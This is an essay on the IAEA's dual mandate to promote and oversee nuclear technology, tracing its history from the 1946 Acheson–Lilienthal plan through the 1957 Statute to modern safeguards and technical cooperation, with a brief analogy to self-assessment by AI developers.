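# Promotion and oversight in one agency: the IAEA, its 1959 agreement with the WHO, and the question for AI

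## What the IAEA and the WHO do, and how promotion can bend oversight

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that both promotes and oversees nuclear technology. It encourages, funds and assists peaceful uses, from power reactors to radiotherapy machines, and it checks the technology and its users for misuse or harm. Lawyers and diplomats call the legal duty to do both a dual mandate. Critics hold that the dual mandate softens the agency's oversight, and that a 1959 agreement let the agency constrain the World Health Organization (WHO) on radiation and health. Defenders answer that states would not have created an agency that only policed them, and that the agreement constrains nobody. The dispute now also interests people who want one international body both to develop advanced artificial intelligence and to judge whether it is safe.

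### The two organisations

States approved the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Article II of the Statute gives the agency two duties. It must try to speed up and increase what atomic energy does for "peace, health and prosperity" in every country. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance "is not used in such a way as to further any military purpose". This second duty is narrower, since it covers only help that the agency gives, requests or supervises. The agency's wider inspection powers came later, from a different treaty.

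Each IAEA member state, of which there were 180 by mid-2025, has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year and approves the budget. A 35-seat Board of Governors does most of the governing. It approves projects, acts on what inspectors find, and appoints the Director General for four years with the Conference's consent. The Statute reserves a block of Board seats for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and the Conference elects the other 22. This design keeps countries with large nuclear industries among those judging safeguards cases year after year.

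Rafael Grossi has been Director General of the IAEA since 2019. According to UIA's directory entry *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, six deputies run six departments under the Director General, with Nuclear Energy separate from Nuclear Safety and Security. The agency therefore divides promotion from much of its oversight, but only below the Director General. Full institutional separation would put them in different bodies with different heads and budgets.

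The WHO, founded in 1948 and based in Geneva, has a single constitutional objective, the highest possible level of health for all peoples, and no duty to advance any particular technology. Member states govern it through a yearly World Health Assembly and an Executive Board. They pay assessed dues, but most of the money comes from voluntary contributions by governments and private donors. Radiation is a small part of the WHO's work, and it shares the subject with the IAEA. The IAEA's Statute requires it to consult the relevant UN agencies when it sets safety standards. The 1959 agreement also commits each body to consult the other before starting work in which the other has a substantial interest. Much of the resulting cooperation is routine. For example, the IAEA's latest budget document mentions a joint publication with the WHO on managing radiotherapy facilities.

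### Safeguards, safety advice and estimates of harm

People use "IAEA oversight" for activities that differ greatly in legal force, and much of the argument about the dual mandate goes wrong because it overlooks these differences.

Safeguards are inspections and accounting meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept them. In his talk *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (2017), Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, points out that states must carry out their safeguards agreements to the letter, and that the detailed legal text gives the agency's staff considerable autonomy as well as strict limits. But inspectors still need states to let them in. Grossi told the General Conference in September 2026 that the agency had done no verification on the ground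 in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June (Dünya, *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*). Earlier that month the Board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council, its first such referral in 20 years according to Financial News, citing the Associated Press (*IAEA Board Refers Iran to UNSC*, 2026).

Nuclear safety, meaning the prevention of accidents and radiation harm, works differently. Article III.A.6 of the Statute authorises the agency to set standards for the "protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property". It must apply them to its own operations and to projects that use its materials or help, but it can apply them elsewhere only if the state asks. Hibbs recounts that the founders expected the agency to inspect installations against these standards much as it inspects for diversion, and that the agency gave up this aim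 in the 1970s because no treaty supported it. The secretariat has sought to make the standards binding since the 1960s, but the Board has never agreed. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the secretariat proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews, and powerful states defeated the proposal. The agency can therefore only advise elsewhere, but its advice has some influence. Governments that sell reactors now urge first-time buyers to invite IAEA reviewers, because the public might suspect a state that refuses.

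The state that has jurisdiction over a reactor is responsible for overseeing it. A national regulator grants the licence and can order a shutdown, powers the IAEA does not have.

Of the agency's tasks, estimating the harm from accidents has the weakest formal basis, and Article II does not mention it. After Chernobyl in 1986, and again after Fukushima, the agency convened or joined groups of experts who estimated what the radiation had done or would do to people. Their conclusions bind no one, but governments and journalists repeat them, so their value depends mostly on the credibility of whoever signs them.

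### Who pays, and for what

Member states pay for the regular budget through assessed dues, and some also give money voluntarily. The technical cooperation programme, which provides equipment, training and expert help, has a separate fund that relies on voluntary contributions towards a yearly target. The figures for 2026 come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

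| Major programme | Regular operating budget, € million | All resources, € million |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 91.3 |
| 2. Nuclear techniques for development and environment | 48.5 | 152.8 |
| 3. Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 139.1 |
| 4. Nuclear verification (mainly safeguards) | 171.4 | 223.7 |
| 5. Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 117.3 |
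| 6. Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 34.6 |
| Total | 436.1 | 758.9 |

A further €6.0 million for capital investment brings the regular budget to €442.1 million. The right-hand column also includes the technical cooperation programme (€129.1 million) and activities for which the agency still has to find donors.

The IAEA spends more of its regular budget on verification (39 per cent) than on its promotional programmes (1, 2 and 6, together 29 per cent). When all resources are counted, the promotional programmes get more, about €279 million against €224 million for verification. But "promotional" is a broad term. Some 58 per cent of the technical cooperation money goes to programme 2, which covers health, food, water and the environment, and a quarter goes to safety. Only €6.9 million, about 5 per cent, goes to nuclear power.

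The IAEA is also short of money. Its members froze the 2026–2027 budget in nominal terms, which the IAEA counts as a cut of 3.8 per cent a year at the prices it expects. In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency could fund its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid that year's dues, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

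Members disagree about what the budget should fund, and they argue in terms of the dual mandate. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, wants a "balance between promotional and non-promotional activities" in the budget and wants savings on staff costs to go to technical cooperation. The European Union also supports technical cooperation, but its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) stresses that safeguards are a legal obligation and will probably need more money as the quantity of material under inspection grows. According to Russia's mission in Vienna, as reported in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), the General Conference in September 2026 adopted none of its five customary resolutions, which set priorities for areas including safeguards, safety and technical cooperation.

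### The agency as advocate

For much of its history the agency promoted nuclear power quietly, through training and planning help. Grossi has been more outspoken. In 2021 he told an industry forum that the agency stood at a crossroads of "normative, promotional, standards-setting" and other roles, and recalled going to the 2019 UN climate conference despite a warning that it did not want to hear from the agency. He also said "we are not selling anything", as World Nuclear News' *IAEA's presence is expanding, says Grossi* reported, and contrasted the agency with the World Nuclear Association, an industry body whose role he called clearly promotional.

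In March 2024 the IAEA and the Belgian government hosted a Nuclear Energy Summit in Brussels, three months after 22 countries pledged to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. If a machine-written digest by AllMind is right, finance for nuclear projects is also becoming easier to get. The digest mentions a change of policy at the World Bank and new memoranda on structuring such finance between the IAEA and two development lenders, the OPEC Fund and CAF. When Grossi opened the General Conference on 14 September 2026, he cited estimates that capacity could more than triple by 2060 and spoke of reactors for AI data centres and merchant ships, according to WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026).

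Linda Pentz Gunter, who directs the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, made the critics' case shortly before the Brussels summit in the CounterPunch article *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power*. She argued that civil nuclear programmes give states the materials and skills for weapons, and named India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as examples. She may well be right that promotion makes the world more dangerous and gives inspectors more to inspect. But this is different from claiming that promotion makes inspectors overlook problems, and her own examples fit poorly with that claim, since she quotes Grossi raising the alarm about Iran's enrichment and about the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine.

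### Three arrangements

A body has a conflict of mandates when doing one duty well gives it a reason to do the other badly. The strength of that reason depends on whose conduct the body is judging, and the cases in the dispute involve three arrangements.

Promotion and oversight can combine in several ways. A promoter may inspect others, as the IAEA does through its safeguards. The agency wants nuclear energy to spread, but it is inspecting the conduct of states. A promoter may instead assess the harm done by what it promotes, as when the IAEA helps to estimate the toll of a reactor accident. A severe finding then damages the cause the agency promotes, whoever ran the reactor. Finally, a developer may judge its own work, as did national atomic agencies that both built and licensed reactors, and as an AI company does when it decides whether its own model is safe to release. A severe finding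 then hurts the developer's own product, schedule and staff.

If the critics' theory is right, trouble should be least common where promoters inspect others and most common where developers judge themselves. The IAEA is barely a developer. Its Statute allows it to acquire plants and run its own operations, but its current programmes mostly help states that run their own.

### How promotion could bend oversight, and how it could help

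Promotion can bend oversight most visibly through the budget. When the same members vote on inspection and assistance together, they can make their support for one conditional on the other, and Hibbs describes a long-standing bargain of this kind between safeguards and technical cooperation. Promotion can also weaken oversight by adding to inspectors' work. The IAEA already applies safeguards to a record amount of material, and its budget document projects rapid growth if states triple nuclear capacity. If promotion succeeds while the budget is frozen, inspectors have more to cover with the same resources, even if nobody is biased.

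Promotion's influence on the choice of questions is harder to see. An assessor can answer every question correctly and still mislead, for example by counting deaths among the most exposed workers but not studying the millions of people with light exposure. Staff careers could have a similar effect. The IAEA Statute calls for staff of the highest technical competence, and most people with that competence trained in national nuclear programmes, to which they may return. This is plausible, but it is very weak evidence of bias until someone measures the effect.

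The IAEA also depends on its members' goodwill. Its inspectors need access, its technical cooperation fund needs donors, and its Director General answers to a Board that includes the leading nuclear states. Any international inspectorate would depend on its members in similar ways, even without a dual mandate, but one that also promotes the technology has to worry about losing customers. Reputation matters too, because a Director General who has told climate summits that the world needs nuclear power would find it awkward to announce that an accident was far worse than people thought.

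Promotion can also improve oversight. An agency that helps to plan reactors employs people who understand them. Hibbs describes a 2006 seminar for two dozen governments interested in nuclear power, where the leader of an East African delegation arrived with a ten-year plan for a first plant and left saying his country would need thirty years. This is one anecdote from a sympathetic witness, but it shows a promoter's expertise restraining a government's plans. Promotion also brings in states. According to Hibbs, technical cooperation is the main reason most members belong. A member that benefits from the agency may also accept its inspectors more readily. Grossi makes a related argument about safety standards, saying that new reactor designs would lack "marketability" without them. A promoter therefore has good reason to be strict before a sale, but less reason after an accident, when being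 strict about the damage does not help sell reactors.

### What would count as evidence

The IAEA's two statutory duties and a few speeches by Grossi are enough to establish the appearance of a conflict. That appearance is harmful in itself, since a finding that nobody trusts is of little use. Showing that the conflict affected the agency's work requires identifying a decision that came out differently because of the promotional duty.

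The most direct proof that promotion had bent oversight would be minutes, drafts or testimony showing officials delaying, narrowing or softening a finding to protect nuclear power. The next best evidence would be competent bodies with no promotional duty repeatedly reaching harsher conclusions from the same data. A single disagreement would not be enough, because scientists differ honestly about low doses of radiation. It would also be evidence if the agency treated states where it had large projects more leniently than states where it had none. Where a country has separated its regulator from its promoter, one can also check whether enforcement changed afterwards.

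Each of these has to beat rival explanations, and the record on nuclear safety shows why. IAEA safety oversight is weak, which fits the critics' theory nicely, until one notices that the secretariat kept asking for stronger powers and governments kept refusing. A body captured by its promotional side would hardly have asked. (Bureaucracies do like authority for its own sake, and some of the governments that refused had nuclear industries to protect, so the episode clears the agency more than it clears promotion.)

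The Iran referral shows that the dual mandate does not stop the Board from acting against a member, but it is a weaker defence of the mandate than it looks. A bomb made under cover of a civilian programme would badly hurt the nuclear industry, so an agency that promotes nuclear power has its own reasons to want such a programme exposed. The harder test is a finding that would hurt the agency's promotional work if severe but not if mild, such as an estimate of how many people a reactor accident will kill.

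## The 1946 plan for one atomic authority and the IAEA Statute of 1957

The first serious plan for an international nuclear body deliberately combined development and oversight. Its American designers first considered a body that would only inspect, but concluded that it would fail, partly because people who only inspect a technology soon stop understanding it. States never created the body they proposed. The IAEA, founded eleven years later, also combines the two roles, but for a different reason, so the 1946 argument supports today's dual mandate less than it seems to.

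### Why inspectors alone would fail

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American position on the control of atomic energy. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three senior executives from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. In about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, which is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

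The consultants began with an idea that was common after Hiroshima, that nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. They unanimously abandoned it. Producing electricity and making bombs require the same ore and much of the same machinery, so an inspector who finds a plant working normally learns little unless he also finds out what the owner means to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people as well as read meters, and keep track of where a country's scientists, and probably its students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find such inspections as obnoxious as anyone else would.

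The politics of inspection worried the consultants even more than the technical difficulties. Each inspection casts doubt on a government's good faith in front of its own citizens. Governments that suspect one another also have a reason to start a secret programme, in case the other side already has one. Inspectors working during a national race would therefore be chasing evasions that the race itself kept producing. The consultants still called inspection a vital part of any system, and wanted to shrink the inspector's task until somebody could do it.

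The consultants proposed to simplify inspection through an international monopoly, and uranium mining shows how it would work. If any nation may mine uranium for peaceful ends, the inspector has to follow the ore from the mine to the refinery and the reactor. If some goes missing, he has to decide whether the owner is careless or is building a bomb, and proof may arrive very late. If only an international body may own or mine uranium, a mine that anyone else opens is illegal from its first day, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". The inspector only has to find the mine, without proving its purpose, and finding it is easier for a body whose own geologists have surveyed the world's deposits. Because mining is the first step towards a bomb, the warning would also come early enough for other states to react. The consultants applied the same reasoning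 to the reactors that make plutonium, then called piles.

This part of the argument still looks sound, although it rested on a guess about geology. Wu (1972) pointed out in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody in 1946 had expected it. This makes the search for unauthorised mines longer, but such a mine would still be a violation in itself.

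The consultants argued separately that the agency holding this monopoly should also do research. An agency with only "negative and repressive functions", they wrote in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, "will not know enough" to recognise new dangers or new ways of evading it. In 1946 an inspector could look for large plants, because the ones at Oak Ridge that separated bomb-grade uranium were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The consultants thought this would probably remain true but was not guaranteed. If a rival found a compact method, inspectors trained on the old plants would not recognise the new one. The international agency therefore had to be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade it, which the consultants thought was possible only if it designed and ran reactors itself. They even wanted it to study atomic explosives.

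The consultants also doubted that a police force could attract or keep good scientists, who would rather work where discoveries were being made than audit factories for signs of bad faith. This is the weakest step in their argument, since no nuclear inspectorate existed in 1946 and they had only their own sense of what scientists like. Wu, writing when the IAEA had been inspecting for ten years, described its inspectors as professionals in the "complicated and uncertain art" of nuclear materials. So a specialist career in inspection did emerge, but it is an imperfect test of the consultants' claim because the IAEA also promotes the technology.

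### The Atomic Development Authority

In the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, work the mines and refineries, build and run every reactor and separation plant that could supply material for a bomb, and sell the by-products. Nations and private firms would keep the activities that the consultants considered harmless, such as running small research reactors and producing medical and industrial isotopes, under licences from the Authority and with fuel leased from it.

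The boundary between the two groups depended on "denaturing", which meant contaminating nuclear fuel so that it could still run a reactor but not readily make a bomb. The consultants warned that later developments might upset this. Wu judged that denaturing had still not been demonstrated in practice 25 years later. The plan therefore based its division between international and national activity partly on a technical forecast that did not come true, though few people were better placed than the consultants to make it.

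The Authority would mostly inspect in the course of other work. Its engineers would visit a licensed reactor to give advice and would see what was going on there. The consultants thought these visitors would learn more than any formal inspector, and that their hosts would mind them less. If the Authority suspected a secret plant somewhere it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let the Authority in.

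### Who would have judged the Authority

This argument mostly explains why a developer would be good at spotting a secret programme on someone else's territory. It gives no reason to trust a developer's verdict on its own plants, where a conflict of mandates ought to be worst.

In one passage, the consultants gave the Authority a "double responsibility of technically effective development, and of safety", and saw an advantage in having the same people plan both. The Authority could leave a deposit in the ground because its output would be hard to audit, or prefer one method of separating uranium because it was easier to control. An outside inspector usually arrives after such choices have been made and the plant has been built. Separating the two jobs would therefore lose some of the benefit of joining them. But the consultants showed only that the Authority would be able to put control ahead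 of output, and gave no reason to expect that it would do so when it also had to produce power and find customers for it.

"Safety" also had a narrow meaning in 1946. The consultants called an activity "safe" or "dangerous" according to whether it could lead to a bomb. Their argument for combining promotion and oversight is about the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, and does not extend to a body that estimates how many people its own reactors have harmed. Wu remarks that the diplomats who took up the plan at the United Nations also paid little attention to the accidents and environmental effects that dominated arguments about nuclear power by the 1970s.

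The Acheson–Lilienthal Report recognized that the Authority would need oversight, but gave the question only about a paragraph. Some organ of the United Nations, "perhaps the Security Council itself", would oversee it, much as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget oversee American agencies. States would also learn about the Authority's work through their nationals on its staff and through the licensing of their reactors. The report left the details to be settled in the charter.

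The consultants' own reasoning makes this answer seem weak. If an inspectorate without laboratories soon loses the ability to recognise a new danger, a committee of diplomats would lose it faster, and the Authority would know far more than its overseer about everything that mattered. Some expertise would have remained outside the Authority, because the consultants wanted universities and companies to do as much harmless research as possible, but all lawful dangerous work would have belonged to the Authority. The consultants also left open who would decide when a "safe" activity had become "dangerous", or the reverse. It might be the member states, an organ of the UN, or the Authority itself, which would then have been setting the limits of its own monopoly.

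The 1946 plan dealt more carefully with theft by a government. The Authority could never defend its plants against the country they stood in, and a UN guard would be little more than a token. The plan therefore proposed to spread plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar facilities on theirs. The government that seized them would still need a year or more to produce enough bombs to influence a war. This protection was ingenious, but it did nothing to guard against the Authority misjudging its own work.

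### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch submitted his version, the Baruch Plan, to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. It kept the international authority but changed the consultants' scheme in several ways. Wu traces these changes in detail.

Mining executives and members of Baruch's own team objected to international ownership of mines, which they thought unmanageable and a violation of the rights of private enterprise. Baruch therefore spoke of the authority's "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer word that allowed national mines to continue under its control. This weakened the best feature of the original plan, because once some national mines are lawful, an inspector who finds one must again work out what it is for. Baruch also doubted that denaturing would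 work, which left less room for national programmes, and he put less emphasis on the idea that developers make the best inspectors.

Baruch's most conspicuous addition was automatic penalties for violations. The consultants had designed a warning system and had not said what should follow a violation, though they privately expected war. Baruch thought a warning was not enough. For cases concerning penalties, he also wanted to remove the veto, by which any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block a decision. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants unanimously opposed sanctions as unworkable, but Truman sided with Baruch.

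Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons, require the destruction of all existing bombs within three months, and have each state punish its own violators. He rejected any weakening of the veto. He later called international ownership of nuclear plants "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because it would let an outside body interfere in a country's economy, and said that no inspection could guarantee peace.

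Baruch's clause on the veto hurt the negotiations, but the two governments also disagreed about who should go first. Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation, recalls in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) that the clause was especially distasteful to Moscow, which had made the veto a condition of joining the UN. The disagreement over who should go first applied to the consultants' original text as well. The Authority's opening task was to survey the world's uranium, so foreign geologists would have entered the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up a bomb. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relied on its bombs to offset the Soviet army, while the Soviet Union relied on keeping the location of its factories secret to protect them from those bombs. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until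 the rest of the world could not arm. Goldschmidt puts the American stock in mid-1946 at about half a dozen weapons, fewer than most people supposed.

American domestic policy did not help either. The Atomic Energy Act of July 1946, which created the US Atomic Energy Commission, forbade sharing industrial nuclear information with other countries until Congress was satisfied that safeguards existed. Britain, now cut off from American help, decided in January 1947 to make its own bomb.

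On 30 December 1946 the UN commission adopted the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The first Soviet reactor had started up less than a week earlier, unknown to the delegates. The commission admitted deadlock in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet nuclear test.

Before then its Western members had worked out the authority's powers in some detail, and had become more cautious about them than the consultants were. They decided that the authority would hold its property only as a trustee for the member states, under rules fixed by treaty. They also refused to let it choose its own policy on where to put plants and stockpiles, since that affected everyone's security. So negotiators who supported the monopoly were already taking decisions away from the authority. But they worried more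 about its power than about whether it would be honest about its mistakes.

The Soviet Union made another offer in June 1947. Nations would keep their mines and plants, and an International Control Commission with its own staff would inspect them periodically, check their accounts and investigate suspected violations. The Western majority found this inadequate, chiefly because it offered so little against undeclared plants. Goldschmidt, who later chaired the IAEA's Board of Governors, thinks a treaty on these lines might have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it, and he notes that the offer closely resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty of two decades later. His view of the arms race is generous, since the Soviet Union wanted the ban on weapons first and a separate treaty on inspection afterwards. But he is right about the resemblance, because the system eventually adopted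 left plants in national hands and sent in inspectors, which was closer to this Soviet proposal than to anything the Americans had supported.

### From Atoms for Peace to the Statute

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower said that an international agency should spread the peaceful uses of the atom in farming, medicine and power generation. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give nuclear material to a common stockpile, from which other countries could draw. According to Time magazine, the idea was attractive partly because a country could get fuel from an international agency without taking on a political commitment to the donor, and nobody could accuse the donor of sinister intent.

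Eisenhower also had a military motive. According to Davenport (2022), in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, he hoped the stockpile would use up Soviet material that might otherwise go into weapons. An article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International credits the whole programme with benefits but describes it as political cover for the largest nuclear build-up in American history.

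Davenport, who directs non-proliferation policy at the Arms Control Association, notes that the speech did not mention safeguards. Governments added them during the negotiations, after realizing that countries receiving nuclear material might divert it to weapons. The consultants of 1946 had wanted their Authority to develop the technology so that it would know enough to police it, whereas the negotiators of the 1950s wanted an agency to spread the technology and added policing to make that acceptable.

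The United States and the Soviet Union began exchanging notes in January 1954. A small group of governments discussed the diversion problem in Geneva in August 1955, twelve governments negotiated a draft in Washington in early 1956, and a much larger conference met that autumn. Countries that produced uranium and countries that expected to receive help often faced each other as rival blocs, and the superpowers were often not the main opponents. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich's article *The Cold War, the developing world*, which draws on archives in four countries and at the UN, finds the understanding between the two superpowers "at times strikingly good".

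The demand for promotion came from the future recipients. Brazil pressed from the start of the Washington talks for a reference to the needs of underdeveloped areas. Many developing countries feared that the agency would entrench existing inequalities, a result some called "atomic colonialism". Several of them, notably India, also resisted strong safeguards because they suspected that the great powers wanted inspections in order to ration the technology. They had grounds for complaint, because under the Statute a state that needed the agency's help would have to open its plants to inspectors, while one that had built bombs without help would not. The Soviet Union took their side on this, as David Holloway's article *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* explains. Moscow was sceptical of Eisenhower's idea at first, but came to see the agency as a source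 of scientific contacts and influence, and did not want the Americans to dominate the peaceful use of atomic energy.

In reports prepared for the 1946 talks, American experts had warned that on-site inspection would not be enough and recommended swift punishment for violators. By the mid-1950s, Davenport writes, the United States no longer insisted on either point. It also dropped the plan for a stockpile that the two superpowers would fill. The agency might have been the world's main fuel supplier, with power over its customers, but it became one that mostly gives advice, training and equipment.

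Eighty-two states took part in the final conference, and all of them supported the text, which the *Michigan Law Review* article *Atoms for Peace: The New International Atomic Energy Agency* called "a truly remarkable result". Seventy signed it on 26 October 1956. The changes since the consultants' plan were considerable:

| | Consultants' plan, 1946 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet proposal, 1947 | IAEA Statute, 1957 |
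|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Authority owns and works them | Authority has "dominion" over them | National | National |
| Plants that could supply a bomb | Authority | Authority | National | National |
| Inspection | Light, and mainly of raw materials | Extensive, with free access | Periodic, at mines and plants | Of projects the agency assists or supervises |
| Response to violations | Left open | Penalties that no state can veto | Recommendations to the Security Council, veto intact | Referral to the Security Council |

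The consultants had wanted control to start at the mine because everything else depended on it. When states drew up detailed safeguards rules for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s, uranium suppliers successfully lobbied to exempt raw materials.

More important for the dual mandate, the IAEA kept the job of promotion but did hardly any development itself. Its staff therefore learn about reactors by helping to plan them, though the 1946 consultants had thought it essential to learn by running them. The main reason for combining promotion and oversight in 1957 was to get states to sign the Statute.

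### Did promotion make oversight possible?

Roehrlich has defended this second reason most fully. According to the Wilson Center's summary of *Inspectors for Peace*, her 2022 history of the agency, she argues that the dual mandate, though apparently contradictory, "was pivotal in ensuring the organization's legitimacy, acceptance, and success". Davenport, reviewing the book, describes a carrot and a stick, with states getting access to nuclear technology and accepting some control over its use in return.

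For its first decade the agency was mainly a scientific and technical organisation. It hired its first inspector two years after it opened and carried out its first inspection only in 1962. By the time it took on its present inspection role, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, it had members, a staff and a Board on which both superpowers sat. It would have been hard to assemble these around inspection alone in 1957, because inspection was the part that many of the founders liked least.

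This shows that promotion brought states in. Nobody tested whether they would have joined a separate inspectorate if, for example, a different body had offered aid on that condition. The need to keep every state in also helps to explain why safeguards were so weak at the start, so the bargain that made oversight possible also limited it. It is valuable for states to accept inspection, but a state may accept it precisely because inspectors cannot see very much.

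Marc Reyes, a historian who has worked in the agency's archives, presses this point in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich* (2024), an otherwise admiring review. Roehrlich asks why an organisation with contradictory missions did not fail, but Reyes doubts that it succeeded. He finds in her own chapters a "hamstrung organization" that the great powers designed to preserve their position and never to hold them accountable. His review opens on the morning of 18 May 1974, when an IAEA inspector visiting India wondered why everyone in his hotel was smirking, then learned from the newspapers that the country had just tested a nuclear device.

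The story does not prove much about the dual mandate, because an inspectorate with the same limited rights and no promotional duties would also have missed the test. Reyes makes a better point, which Roehrlich herself concedes, that states receiving nuclear assistance have been more likely to pursue weapons. Some of them may have sought the assistance because they already wanted weapons, so the correlation does not show that aid caused the weapons programmes. It does mean that the assistance the agency offered to get states to join could also help them towards the programmes its inspectors were looking for.

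The two historians disagree more about how much to expect from such an agency than about what happened. Reyes measures it against a policeman who could restrain the great powers, which none of the governments in the 1956 negotiations seems to have been offering. Roehrlich measures it against having no agency at all, and by that standard the dual mandate does well. Her thesis can also be checked. If states tolerated inspection for the sake of assistance, recipients should have demanded more assistance whenever the inspectors' job grew, as it did very suddenly after 1970.

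## Technical cooperation and safeguards inside the IAEA

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the IAEA's inspectors much more to do after 1970, though not in states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which did not have to accept safeguards. Article IV offered the other parties something in return by affirming the right of all parties to take part in exchanges of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses. Developing states could therefore cite the treaty when they asked that assistance keep pace with safeguards, as one would expect from Roehrlich's thesis.

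Critics of technical cooperation argue that it spreads the capability to make weapons and that an agency keen to help states is lenient when it inspects them. Only leniency would be a conflict between the agency's mandates. Researchers have hardly any evidence of leniency but a good deal on the spread of capability, though they disagree about what it means.

### From request to approval

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme because the United States pays about a quarter of its budget. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) reports that the IAEA spent over $93 million on the programme in 122 countries and territories in 2007. In June 2008 it had 1,290 projects under way, each lasting three to four years on average. Many had little to do with reactors and instead helped to eradicate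 tsetse flies, breed better crops and control disease. The IAEA also awarded about 1,600 fellowships a year for study abroad.

The agency approves projects in a two-year cycle. In the period GAO studied, governments began submitting ideas in September of the year before approval. IAEA officials screened these through the autumn, and governments developed the ones that passed into full proposals by March. An officer from the technical cooperation department worked on each project with a specialist from each department with relevant expertise and a liaison officer representing the country that had asked for help. By July the secretariat had decided which proposals to back. Member states discussed these during the General Conference in September, and a committee of the Board of Governors considered them in November. The Board then gave final approval to each project for its whole life.

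The secretariat shares proposals only with the requesting country while they are being developed. Other governments, including those that will vote on them as Board members, have no formal way to see them until late in the cycle. By then projects are harder to change, and any objection becomes a diplomatic dispute. American officials told GAO that they would much rather raise their concerns early.

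Since 2004 the agency's Safeguards Department has checked project proposals for proliferation risk and reviewed every purchase requested under existing projects. The agency also applies safeguards to whatever it supplies in four sensitive areas: enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel, producing heavy water, and handling plutonium or fuel that contains it. Officials at the US nuclear laboratories considered this list too short. They pointed out that a country could use knowledge of ordinary power reactors to design a reactor for making plutonium, and that even routine practice in handling radioactive materials gives people skills that a weapons programme needs.

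In 2007, 62 states paid less than their expected share into the programme's voluntary fund, and 47 paid nothing. GAO suggested withholding a matching percentage of their aid. US officials replied that the Board was unlikely to agree, because members regard access to technical cooperation as a right. For the same reason, the agency had no policy on when a rich country should stop receiving help, and 13 states that the UN classed as high-income were still getting it. A programme that cannot refuse aid to members who do not pay or no longer need it is also badly placed to refuse members under suspicion.

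### What the American auditors found

GAO found that neither the United States nor the IAEA systematically limited assistance to countries where terrorism or proliferation was a concern. Its staff analysed IAEA financial records for 1997 to 2007 and interviewed officials in Washington, at the US laboratories and in Vienna.

| Country | Technical cooperation, 1997–2007, $ million | Why GAO singled it out |
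|---|---|---|
| Iran | 15.6 | US list of state sponsors of terrorism |
| Syria | 14.5 | US list of state sponsors of terrorism |
| Cuba | 13.7 | US list of state sponsors of terrorism |
| Sudan | 11.9 | US list of state sponsors of terrorism |
| Pakistan | 17.3 | Outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Israel | 3.9 | Outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| India | 3.4 | Outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

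The four countries on the terrorism list received $55.7 million, the figure that made the news. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it was spread over 11 years, at about $1.3 million per country per year, and paid for 111 projects ranging from medicine and crops to nuclear power. In 2007 Ethiopia received more than either Iran or Syria. The terrorism list is also a poor guide to proliferation because the United States draws it up for a different purpose, and the IAEA has no duty to follow it.

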